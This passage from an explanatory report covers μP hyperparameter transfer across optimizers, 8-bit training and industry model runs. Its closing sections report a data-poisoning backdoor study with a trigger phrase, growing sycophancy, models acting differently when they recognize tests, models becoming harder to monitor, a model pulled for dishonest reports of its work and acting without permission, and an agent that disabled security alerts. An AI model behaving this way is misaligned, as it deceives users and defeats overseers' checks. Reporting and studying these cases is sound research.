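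When Małaśnicki and colleagues instead added experts while keeping one active, the best learning rate fell slightly. The shift was close to the noise, but its direction agrees with the batch-size rule, since each expert then sees fewer tokens. Researchers have not settled on one scheme for these models, and *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proposes another, the maximally scale-stable parameterization.

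### Fourier neural operators

The scaling dimensions discussed so far all affect sums, but Fourier neural operators, which learn to solve the differential equations of physics, have one, K, that affects a maximum. Their main layer splits its input into waves of different frequencies, keeps the K lowest along each of the input's d axes, and multiplies each frequency it keeps by its own matrix. The layer therefore has about K^d matrices, and with three axes, raising K from 3 to 24 increases a four-layer model from 1.7 million to 906 million parameters.

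Li, Yoo and Yang (2025), in *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators*, derived the rule for K. The matrices act on separate frequencies, so the most that the layer can lengthen its input is set by whichever matrix stretches most. The largest of N random numbers from a bell curve grows only as √(log N). With N = K^d, the initial standard deviation and the Adam rate must therefore shrink as

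1/√(d log K).

The new rule lowers the learning rate by a factor of only 1.7 when K goes from 3 to 24. Under standard parametrization (SP), the best learning rate for a fluid-flow problem fell by a factor of 2.4 over that range, from 0.0018 to 0.00074. Under the new rule, the best rate before this scaling stayed nearly constant, apart from some irregular values at small K. The derivation assumes that the entries of each update are independent, the opposite of what μP usually assumes about width.

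Tuning on a small model and transferring the settings gave a test error of 5.34% on this problem, compared with 5.69% for tuning the large model directly, and took 30% as much compute. On a smaller two-dimensional problem, transfer lowered the error only from 1.25% to 1.22% and took 38% more compute, because training the proxy did not take much less compute than training the target.

### Muon and related optimizers

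The spectral condition gives Muon's width rule almost directly, because it requires a spectral norm proportional to √(fan-out/fan-in) for each update, whatever the optimizer.

Muon's updates are about equally strong in every direction, so their spectral norm is about the learning rate η for a matrix of any size. The learning rate must therefore be proportional to √(fan-out/fan-in), which does not change with width n for a square hidden matrix, whereas Adam's hidden learning rate falls as 1/n. The entries of Muon's update have a typical size of η/√n, and if an implementation multiplies them by √n to match Adam's, Muon's learning rate must fall as 1/√n.

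This rule requires a weaker assumption than the rule for Adam. An update that is equally strong in all directions scales the length of every input by the same factor, so its immediate effect does not depend on how well the update aligns with the input. For a square matrix with the usual initial weights, the first relative weight update is about η at every width, and the alignment ratio starts near one instead of falling to one during training.

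Muon's learning rate transferred poorly across width in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments but well across depth in Zheng and colleagues'. Getting the size of a single update right does not determine the combined effect of thousands of updates. Jiang and colleagues describe a rigorous mean-field theory for Muon as largely an open problem. Li, Yoo and Yang cite Ishikawa and Karakida's 2024 extension of μP to second-order optimizers, which rescale the gradient using estimates of the loss's curvature.

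### Training with 8-bit numbers

Computers multiply matrices faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but these shorter formats cover a narrow range. One version of FP8, the 8-bit format on recent AI chips, has full precision only for magnitudes between 1/64 and 448. μP keeps activations from growing or shrinking with width, but it doesn't ensure that weights and gradients fall within such a range. At width 4,096, hidden weights start with a standard deviation of 1/64, so about two-thirds of them are too small for full precision. Gradients also shrink as width increases, which is why the 2022 GPT-3 model needed 32-bit numbers.

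The usual remedy is to measure the numbers during training and rescale them as needed, which adds complexity. Unit Scaling instead calculates fixed scaling factors in advance, so that all weights, activations and gradients start with a variance of one. Blake and colleagues combined it with μP using the symmetry between a layer's multiplier A, initial standard deviation B and Adam learning rate C. For a hidden layer of width 4,096, taking θ = 1/64 gives the following change.

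| | μP | u-μP |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier A | 1 | 1/64 |
| Initial standard deviation B | 1/64 | 1 |
| Adam rate C | η/4,096 | η/64 |

In exact arithmetic, the two layers would train identically. In FP8, the u-μP weights start near the middle of the format's range because the layer applies the factor of 1/64 only after the multiplication. Fixed factors in the backward pass likewise start the gradients near the middle of the range.

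The numbers aren't guaranteed to stay near one during training, but they stayed close enough for Blake and colleagues to convert the inputs of most matrix multiplications directly to FP8, with very little loss in performance. They didn't need to measure or rescale anything first.

Fixing the initialization scale at one also simplifies tuning. In ordinary μP, the best learning rate and the best initialization scale depend on each other, because the relative size of an update depends on their ratio. u-μP removes the initialization scale and the base width from the search. Sweeping only the learning rate then reached nearly the lowest loss, whereas earlier μP searches often needed hundreds of random trials.

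The table below shows how each rule came about and how far researchers have tested it. "Derived" means that researchers predicted the rule by calculation before the experiments, often under simplifying assumptions.

| Change from proxy to target | Basis | Largest tested range |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size and training length, with AdamW | Derived for batch size, observed for length | 1.6 to 26 billion tokens in the main text |
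| Sequence length | Observed | Small transformers, from 128 tokens |
| Dropout | Neither | None |
| Separate settings for each type of weight | Observed | 50 million to 1.3 billion parameters in the main text |
| Width of a mixture-of-experts model | Derived | Widths 128 to 2,048 |
| Number and size of experts, fixed active share | Derived | 51 million to 2 billion total parameters |
| Share of experts that are active | Neither | Small models, where the best rate shifted |
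| Width, with Muon | Derived | From width 128, where the best rate shifted |
| FP8 numbers, with u-μP | Derived for the start of training, observed after it | Learning rate transferred from width 256 to 4,096 |
| Frequencies in a Fourier neural operator | Derived | 3 to 24 per dimension, up to 906 million parameters |

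## What industry training runs show

Lingle and the Google DeepMind team trained their models to test scaling rules. Other developers have used μP to train models of up to 111 billion parameters for release. The table lists five model families whose developers describe how they used μP.

| Family | Developer | Proxy | Largest model trained with μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT (2023) | Cerebras Systems | 40 million parameters | 2.7 billion |
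| MiniCPM (2024) | Tsinghua University and ModelBest | 40 to 500 million | 2.4 billion |
| YuLan-Mini (2024) | Renmin University of China | 200 million | 2.4 billion |
| Falcon-H1 (2025) | Technology Innovation Institute | 500 million | 34 billion |
| Command A (2025) | Cohere | "Considerably smaller" than the target | 111 billion |

For other well-known models, including GPT-4 and Grok, the evidence that developers used μP is indirect.

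### A comparison at five sizes

Only the Cerebras-GPT family includes matching models trained with and without μP. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (*Cerebras-GPT*, 2023) trained seven language models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, under the standard parametrization (SP), and trained the five smallest sizes again under μP. They trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter.

The team tuned three settings on the proxy: the base learning rate, the initialization scale and a multiplier on the embeddings. The proxy had 32 layers and a width of 256, and each of the 200 random trials used 600 million tokens. By the 6ND approximation, the search took about 3% as much compute as training the 2.7-billion-parameter model. The team then used the best base rate, 0.006, at all five sizes. For the SP models, they took learning rates from earlier work, and these rates fell from 0.0006 to 0.0002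 as the models grew.

The losses below are on held-out text from the Pile, a large public dataset. Accuracy is an average over seven tests of common-sense reasoning.

| Parameters | SP loss | μP loss | Change in loss | SP accuracy | μP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 2.608 | 2.588 | −0.8% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| 256 million | 2.349 | 2.359 | +0.4% | 34.7% | 35.1% |
| 590 million | 2.181 | 2.155 | −1.2% | 37.0% | 37.9% |
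| 1.3 billion | 1.997 | 1.984 | −0.7% | 41.0% | 41.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.834 | 1.846 | +0.7% | 46.2% | 46.1% |

Dey, Gosal and colleagues report that μP lowered the loss by 0.43% on average relative to a curve fitted to the SP models. Comparing the models pair by pair gives about 0.3%. They put the standard deviation between repeated runs at about 0.35%, which gives the average of five differences a standard error of about 0.2%. An advantage of 0.3% could therefore well be chance. The two largest SP models in their table also used cosine learning-rate decay, while every μP model used linear decay, which the team found tends to work better. They think they were lucky with the SP settings at 2.7 billion parameters.

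The μP models' losses also followed a smooth curve more closely, deviating from it by 0.04%, compared with 0.66% for the SP models. This would be expected if the copied settings suited every size about equally well, while the SP settings suited some sizes better than others. But random variation between runs should by itself produce a deviation of 0.35%, so the μP losses would probably deviate more if the experiment were repeated.

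*Tensor Programs V* suggests giving the proxy a batch size similar to the target's. The Cerebras team found that the proxy's batch size only has to exceed its critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches bring little benefit. Below that point, they recommend lowering the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Apple's researchers later tested a square-root rule, which lowers the learning rate less steeply.

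### Learning rates tested near full size

Of the five teams, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, came closest to sweeping the learning rate on the target itself. Their two released models have 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings. They swept the learning rate at 40, 100, 300 and 500 million parameters, and the best base rate stayed near 0.01. They then ran what they call a simple validation at 2.1 billion parameters, where 0.01 again gave the lowest loss. A coarse grid can hide a shift of a factor of two or more, as earlier sweeps show, but it would have revealed a large failure of transfer.

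The MiniCPM team followed the μP recipe except for its attention scaling, which they left out. They also used the 1/√L depth multiplier from *Tensor Programs VI*, although that paper had found it unsatisfactory for blocks with several layers of weights. Their stable learning rate agrees with Apple's result for the same multiplier. It doesn't conflict much with the drift in the CompleteP experiments, which appeared over a 64-fold range of depths, because MiniCPM's 12-fold range of model sizes allows only a much smaller change in depth.

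*Complete-muE* (2026) proposes transfer rules for mixture-of-experts models. Its language-model sweeps use proxies with a width of 128 and 32 layers, trained on about 6.6 billion tokens by default. It then evaluates its large language models on 13 benchmarks. Like the GPT-3 test of 2022, this evaluation can't show whether the copied settings are the best ones.

### Runs that added other methods

*YuLan-Mini* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) shows that a μP-style recipe doesn't by itself guarantee stable training. The team reported severe instability while developing their model, which has 56 layers and was small enough to train on 56 GPUs. They studied the problem on a proxy with 200 million parameters, using a high learning rate of 0.01 to expose it. They wanted the best performance they could get without the loss diverging or the gradient steadily rising.

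They settled on a combination of remedies:

- an initialization similar to μP's;
- WeSaR, a method that gives each weight matrix its own trainable scale;
- a warmup lasting 10 billion tokens;
- a value of 10⁻¹⁵ for Adam's ε;
- a small penalty that keeps the output logits from drifting.

With these, they trained the full model on 1.08 trillion tokens at a global learning rate of 0.01. They chose such a high rate because they expected it to leave more room for improvement when the rate fell in the final phase of training. The run therefore didn't test whether the proxy's best learning rate was also best for the target. It is also impossible to tell how much of the eventual stability came from the initialization. The trainable scales make the result even harder to interpret, since trainable gains in the normalization layers disrupted transfer most in Lingle's experiments.

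The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi changed its tuning method between model families. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a search on the actual model, in which the team tried learning rates on a logarithmic grid during warmup and kept the one with the lowest loss when warmup ended. This search takes little compute and needs no scaling rule, but it selects the rate that works best at the very start of a long run, and Apple's experiments with schedules showed that such a rate can be wrong later.

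TII used μP for its Falcon-H1 models, which combine attention with state-space layers. State-space layers process text by updating a compact summary of what came before, so the team couldn't copy the published rules for transformers unchanged. They put the width scaling into fixed multipliers on each layer's output, one of the equivalent forms that the symmetry between A, B and C allows. They also tuned these multipliers, along with separate weight-decay settings for different layers. The 500-million-parameter model has 35 tuned μP multipliers, so TII used μP as a framework for a much larger search than one for a single base learning rate.

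TII also used a simple form of μP to choose the shape of its 1.5-billion-parameter models. The team compared five shapes, from 30 layers with a width of 2,560 to 87 layers with a width of 1,536, and made the learning rate inversely proportional to width. They applied no depth rule, which according to the CompleteP experiments should have put the deepest model at a disadvantage, yet that model reached the lowest loss.

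TII has since moved away from tuning the multipliers by hand. In a post on its later Falcon-H1-Tiny models, it explains that work on combining μP with the Muon optimizer led it to multipliers that the model learns during training. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) uses the 35 tuned values as the baseline for the learned ones. It sweeps the learning rate separately for each version, in steps of √2, which is fairer than giving the baseline a rate chosen for another configuration. The final tests run for 24 times the compute-optimal length. YuLan-Mini's trainable scales follow a similar idea, so two of the five teams have let training adjust scales that μP would fix in advance.

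### The largest documented run

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a model with 111 billion parameters, the largest whose developers say they used μTransfer. Cohere did most of its tuning on much smaller proxy models and copied the settings without retuning them. It repeated the sweeps for each model size because each sweep assumes a fixed number of layers. The proxies were therefore presumably as deep as their targets but narrower, like the proxy in the 2022 GPT-3 test. Matching the depth avoids the dispute over depth rules, but the proxies take more compute to train and one sweep can't be used for the whole model family.

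Cohere had to intervene very little during training to deal with loss spikes or other instability, even though it used 8-bit numbers for many of the matrix multiplications. Training entirely in 8 bits slightly reduced performance on later tests, but some additional steps in 16 bits restored it.

μP may have contributed to this stability, but so may other choices. The model has no biases, which the company credits with improving stability at large scale, and it kept its main weights and its most sensitive calculations in 32 bits. Cohere gives neither the proxy's size nor the results of its sweeps, so outsiders can't judge how close the copied learning rate was to the best one.

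### Indirect evidence about other models

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 described a technique called MetaP for setting each layer's learning rate and initial scale. According to Meta, the chosen values transfer across width, depth, batch size and number of training tokens. The name and description resemble μP and its extensions, which is evidence that Meta used some form of hyperparameter transfer for Llama 4. The announcement doesn't give the scaling rules, the size of the proxy models or how Meta measured success. The claim about batch size and training length goes beyond the original μP theory.

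The evidence for Grok is a set of numbers. In 2024 xAI published code for running Grok-1, which has a width of 6,144 and attention heads of size 128. The code contains three fixed multipliers:

| Where it applies | Value | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 78.4 | √6,144, as in the original transformer of 2017 |
| Attention scores | 0.088 | 1/√128, the usual attention scaling |
| Output logits | 0.577 | 1/√3 |

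Only the last of these suggests μP. If the output weights start with SP's variance of 1/n, multiplying the logits by 1/√3 has the same effect at initialization as μP with a base width of 2,048, a third of Grok-1's width. This reading is plausible because Greg Yang, who led the work on μP, co-founded xAI. But the code is for running the model, not training it, so it doesn't include the learning rates that would confirm this.

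OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 lists *Tensor Programs V* among its references and mentions optimization methods that behave predictably across scales, but it does not disclose the model's size or training method. The reference shows that the GPT-4 team knew about μP, which is unsurprising because several of the μP paper's authors worked at OpenAI, but it does not show that the team used it.

The published settings of a single finished model can't rule μP out either, because if the base width is the target's own width, the target is an ordinary SP model. For example, the technical reports for DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 each give a single peak learning rate for the whole model, 0.00022 for V3 and 0.0002 for K2. That looks like SP, but it would look the same if the developers had tuned proxies under μP with the base width set to the target's width. Only an account of the tuning could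 show which method they used.

Even proof that a company used μP wouldn't show whether the best settings stay the same at large scale. Lingle points out that establishing this would take extensive sweeps at that scale.

### Fitting a formula instead

A developer can also keep SP, find the best settings for many small runs and fit a formula to them. DeepSeek did this for its first language models, released with a technical report in January 2024. From runs that used between 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, its researchers obtained

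- learning rate = 0.3118 · C^−0.125
- batch size in tokens = 0.2920 · C^0.3271

where C is the training compute. Their largest model had 67 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so C was about 8 × 10²³. The formulas then give a learning rate of 0.00032 and a batch of about 19 million tokens, which match the values that DeepSeek used.

This target required 40,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. Across that range, an error of 0.02 in the learning-rate exponent would change the predicted rate by about 24%. If the loss curve were as flat as the one for Lingle's 10-billion-parameter model, that change would raise the loss by less than 0.001. This flatness therefore helps fitted formulas as much as it helps hyperparameter transfer.

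Formulas from different teams can disagree by much more than this. Zhou and colleagues found that the best learning rate scales as N^−0.22 · D^−0.35, where N is model size and D is the amount of training data. If N and D both grow as √C, where C is compute, the rate falls as C^−0.285, compared with C^−0.125 in DeepSeek's formula. Over a 40,000-fold increase in compute, it would drop to about a twentieth of its starting value by the first formula and only to about a quarter by the second.

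Batch size could account for this gap. DeepSeek's batches grow as C^0.327, and under the square-root rule for Adam, this growth alone should raise the best learning rate as C^0.164. Without that increase, DeepSeek's rate would fall as C^−0.289, almost the same as in the other formula. The match may be a coincidence, since the two teams also used different architectures and schedules. Still, because the best learning rate depends on batch size, a developer can't combine one team's learning-rate formula with another team's batch-size policy.

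Changing the architecture can also require a new formula. In 2025, researchers at Inclusion AI, part of the Chinese company Ant Group, fitted their own rules for learning rate and batch size to mixture-of-experts models in a study that trained more than 300 models.

Some developers combine μP with fitted formulas. The MiniCPM team used μP for the learning rate but fitted a formula for the batch size, using models with 9, 30 and 170 million parameters. The best batch size in tokens was 1.21 × 10⁹/L^6.24, where L is the loss, or about 1.3 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 4 million at a loss of 2.5. The formula requires a rough prediction of the loss before training starts, but it gives a batch size, which μP's width rules do not cover.

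Weight decay and repeated data are another such gap. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, studied models that pass over a limited dataset many times. They found the best learning rate and weight decay for each combination of model size, dataset size and number of passes, then fitted power laws to these optima. The best weight decay rose steeply with both model size and the number of passes. At 16 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, their rule gave losses within 0.01 of the best on every axis they tested. Each of the earlier rules they considered would miss the optimum on at least one axis.

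This is a research result, not a production run, and its most striking recommendation goes well beyond the evidence for it. Vegesna and colleagues extrapolate their law for the loss to 5 trillion tokens of data and 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. One of their hyperparameter fits uses 50 million tokens, a dataset 100,000 times smaller. Accuracy at 16 times the fitted compute is weak evidence for predictions that far away.

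Fitting a curve requires no changes to the model's code and can cover training length, batch size and weight decay together. The compute it takes depends on how many of these a developer wants to vary. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models to map learning rate and batch size, whereas Cerebras, using μP, needed 200 short runs of a single small proxy model. Transferring a setting also avoids extrapolating from a fitted curve, but it relies on a scaling rule that may become less accurate as models grow.

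### What the reports leave out

Among the five documented model families, only MiniCPM's developers describe comparing learning rates at a size close to the target model's, and only Cerebras trained matching models without μP. For the others, a successful run shows only that the copied learning rate was good enough. The loss changes so little near the best learning rate that a company that copied a slightly wrong one would have no reason to suspect another was better.

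Comparing a new model with older ones doesn't solve this problem, because developers change the data, the architecture and the length of training at the same time. Any of these can outweigh the effect of a moderately wrong learning rate.

Published reports are also a biased sample, because developers write them about models they decided to release. A team that tried μP, ran into trouble and went back to its old recipe would have little reason to publish the attempt, and outsiders would see only a standard recipe. We therefore can't calculate μP's success rate, because the number of failures is unknown. The YuLan-Mini team's account of instability is useful partly because such accounts are rare, but it too comes from a run that ended well.

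The missing test would be to train the target model three times, at half the copied learning rate, at the copied rate and at double that rate. This would triple the compute, which transfer is meant to avoid. Stopping the extra runs early would use less compute but could mislead, because the best rate early in training may not be the best for the whole run. Comparing rates on a model somewhat smaller than the target, as MiniCPM did, is a more practical compromise. For a 111-billion-parameter model, even a test model a tenth of the size would be larger than any in Lingle's sweeps.

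## What transferred hyperparameters imply about a model's behavior

Suppose Cohere had trained its 111-billion-parameter model at three learning rates and found that the one copied from the smaller proxy was best. The company would know that it had trained the model well, but not whether the model gives truthful answers or follows its instructions. Predicting a target's behavior from a proxy's best learning rate requires several more inferences, about the target's loss, what it has learned, which tasks it can do and how it acts when people use it, and the evidence is weaker at each step.

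### From the learning rate to the loss

Because a copied learning rate doesn't determine the target's loss, a developer who wants to predict that loss still needs a scaling law.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, fitted such a law to μP networks of different widths. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet and transformers on Wikipedia articles (Wikitext-103). The training loss closely followed C·n^(−β) + D, where n is the width and C, β and D are fitted constants. Theories that treat a finite network as a small correction to the infinite one predict β = 1 for every task. The fitted values differed between the tasks and were far from 1, so these theories could not have been used to predict the wide networks' losses from a single narrow network.

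The best-known prediction of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Shortly after training began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code. It fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is now compute, to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Hyperparameter transfer can help with such predictions if it keeps runs of every size about equally well tuned, as it may have done for Cerebras-GPT.

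### Whether wide and narrow networks learn the same thing

Two networks can have the same loss but predict different examples correctly, so Vyas and colleagues compared their μP networks example by example during training. For held-out images and tokens, they recorded the score each network assigned to the correct answer and measured how far it was from the widest network's score.

Internal features are harder to compare, because the units in a layer of width 128 have no counterparts in a layer of width 512. The team therefore compared quantities that don't depend on the number of units, such as how similarly a layer represents each pair of inputs and how values are distributed across the layer's units. In transformers, they also compared the attention matrices, which record how much each token attends to every other token.

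Early in training, wide enough networks matched on all of these, as well as on the loss. Networks under the neural tangent parametrization did not, so width alone doesn't produce the match. The width needed depended on the task. The table lists the width at which the loss roughly matched that of wider networks for the whole run.

| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | One pass over 5 million images | 128 |
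| ImageNet, photographs | Four passes, with random alterations to the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text | One pass | About 4,000 |

On the two harder tasks, narrower networks kept up with the wide ones for a while and then fell behind, the narrowest first. This limits what researchers can learn about a language model from its proxy. The proxy for GPT-3 had a width of 256, and its target trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens as Wikitext-103 has words. Such a proxy probably stops resembling its target early in the run.

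Training the proxy many times and averaging the outputs doesn't solve the problem. Averaging removes the variation caused by random initial weights, but Vyas and colleagues found that an average of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. They call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width. Suppose a very wide network has a loss of 3.00, a narrow one 3.30, and an average of many narrow ones 3.25. Random variation then accounts for 0.05 of the gap and bias for 0.25. In the actual experiments, bias also accounted for much more of the gap than random variation did at narrow widths.

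In a simplified lazy network, the team traced this bias to how the task divides among the directions in which the network learns. Width hardly affected the speed of learning in each direction, but narrow networks had more of the task in the slow directions. The trained CIFAR-5m classifiers showed a similar pattern.

Training on repeated data weakened the agreement further. When the networks trained for many passes over 200,000 images, their training losses did not converge even at the largest widths, although their test results did. With 50,000 images, half of them wrongly labeled, averages of narrow networks sometimes beat averages of wide ones.

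These findings are limited evidence about a target model, since a wider network is worth training only where its predictions differ from the proxy's. Vyas and colleagues also caution that they held training time fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer.

Two models that agree closely on single tokens can still write very different answers. If they choose the same next token 99% of the time given the same text, and their disagreements are independent, they will write the same 200-token answer only about 13% of the time. Most of the differences might be harmless rewordings, but one could determine whether a model refuses a request or agrees to it.

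### Lower loss and better answers

In the 2022 GPT-3 test, the μP model had a lower validation loss than the rerun with the original hyperparameters. It also scored higher on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. But on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, it scored 74.7% against the rerun's 77.1% when the prompt included worked examples.

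LAMBADA's test set has about 5,150 passages. If the two results are independent, the choice of passages gives the 2.4-point difference a standard error of about 0.8 points, so that choice probably doesn't explain the difference. But the team trained each model only once, so the random seed or other differences between the runs may be responsible. Either way, the model with the lower average loss did not score better on every task.

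Developers can sometimes predict task results directly. OpenAI used runs with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the predictions were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

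The same report describes a case where extrapolation would have given the wrong prediction. The hindsight neglect test measures whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed earlier experiments and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging, but it covers an easier problem, predicting which of two datasets produces the better model. The team trained models of up to a billion parameters on 25 datasets. Ranking the datasets by results at 150 million parameters identified the better one at a billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.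 A small model can therefore be good enough for choosing between two options even if it can't predict either one's score.

Random seeds limit these predictions even when model size is fixed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT is old and small, and a current model would handle the swapped sentences easily. But in these runs, identical hyperparameters and nearly identical average scores did not determine how the model handled them.

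OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a more favorable view of average loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* listed the abilities its models had at different levels of log-perplexity, another name for average loss. OpenAI measured log-perplexity mainly on its internal code.

| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
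| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

If these are natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. This increase looks modest compared with the change in ability. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

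The loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text. Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

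### Conduct measured at several sizes

A model's conduct is what it does with its abilities, for example whether it reports its own work honestly or stays within the task it was given. Researchers can find out whether conduct changes with size only by measuring it at several sizes, and those who have done so found that it changes in some cases and stays the same in others.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The largest models would have needed about 5,000 if the attack required a fixed share of the training data.

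In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters with prompts in which a person described their own views and then asked a question on which people with different views disagree. Larger models were more likely to give the answer that the person would favor, a tendency called sycophancy. This was true even before any training on human feedback, so a test on a small model would have understated the sycophancy of a larger one.

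Neither study tested μP, and the theory behind μP would not have predicted either result. The behavior in the gibberish attack is also very simple, so it may be a poor guide to more complicated ones, such as deceiving a user only in certain situations.

Models of different sizes are also hard to compare because the same test can measure different things in different models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. A model that recognizes a test may act differently in it. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how someone might be evaluating them heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. The tests were still useful, since models that scored better also tended to behave better in real use. But if a large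 model recognizes a test and a small one doesn't, a difference in their scores is hard to interpret.

Larger models may also be harder to observe. OpenAI reports in *People must remain in control of the future* that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. These generations differ in much more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. But it means that methods for checking a small model's behavior may not work on its successor.

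### What happens after pretraining

In nearly all the experiments on μP, researchers transferred hyperparameters for pretraining. After pretraining, developers train a model further, often with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for outputs that score well, and give it tools and instructions. The model's behavior depends on these later steps and on the pretraining data, as the poisoning experiments demonstrate for the data, none of which can be inferred from the pretraining learning rate.

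In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *Wall Street Journal* reporting, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gives two reasons. The new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to keep the base model and put it through further RL. That plan makes sense only if the company expects the same pretrained network, with the same pretraining hyperparameters, to behave acceptably after different later training.

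Some failures appear only when a model has tools and enough time to use them. In one case OpenAI described, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied the instruction to monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A small text-only proxy could not have revealed this failure, because it would have had no alerts to disable. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

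The method that has best predicted models' behavior starts from the finished model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI call it Deployment Simulation, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes it. The researchers take real, anonymized conversations with an earlier model, have the new model rewrite the next response, and count how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. After release, they compare these counts with the model's behavior in real use.

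They tested this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehavior. When a category's frequency changed significantly between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at any data from real use. It already knew the outcomes for the three older models, which makes those results weaker evidence.

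Deployment Simulation requires an existing model, so it can inform a decision to release the model but not a decision to train it. Hyperparameter transfer provides information before the expensive training run begins, but only about how to carry out the run.

### The comparison with wind tunnels

Engineers in other fields infer how a large object will behave from a small copy. For example, a car maker can estimate the drag on a car by testing a model a third of its size. The airflow depends mainly on the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the air's kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density). If the air is the same, the engineers must triple the wind speed to keep this number unchanged.

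| | Full-size car | One-third model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Air speed | 30 m/s | 90 m/s |
| Reynolds number | 9 million | 9 million |
| Speed relative to sound | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Drag is proportional to the frontal area times the square of the speed. The model has a ninth of the car's area and nine times its squared speed, so the drag on both is the same. The last row doesn't match, but this hardly matters because air behaves almost as if it were incompressible below about 0.3 times the speed of sound.

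The method works because physicists know the equations of fluid flow. When they write the equations without units, the size of the object enters only through a few dimensionless numbers. If those numbers match and the shapes are the same, the whole flow pattern matches, including features nobody considered in advance.

μP resembles this in one respect, since it keeps the sizes of activations and updates fixed as the network widens. But width is itself a number without units, and so are the number of training steps and the number of tokens per parameter. A wider target can't match its proxy's width, because the extra width is what the developer is paying for. Researchers don't even agree on what to hold fixed for the learning rate. μP fixes the spectral norm of each update, while Kosson and colleagues' measurements favor fixing an update's overall size relative to the weights for most of training.

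A partial match can still be useful, as it is in ship design. A model ship at 1/25 scale makes waves like the real ship's if it moves at a fifth of the speed, but its Reynolds number is 1/125 of the real ship's. Naval engineers match the waves, calculate the friction separately with a formula, and check the method against trials of full-size ships.

Scaling laws and large runs such as GPT-4 are rough equivalents of that formula and those trials for predicting loss, but there are no equivalents for predicting behavior. Nobody knows which numbers would have to match for a small model's honesty to predict a large one's, or how to correct for those that don't. The 250 documents in the poisoning experiments come closest to such a number, but they concern only one behavior, and researchers had to measure the number at every model size to learn that it was constant.

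### Cleaner comparisons between sizes

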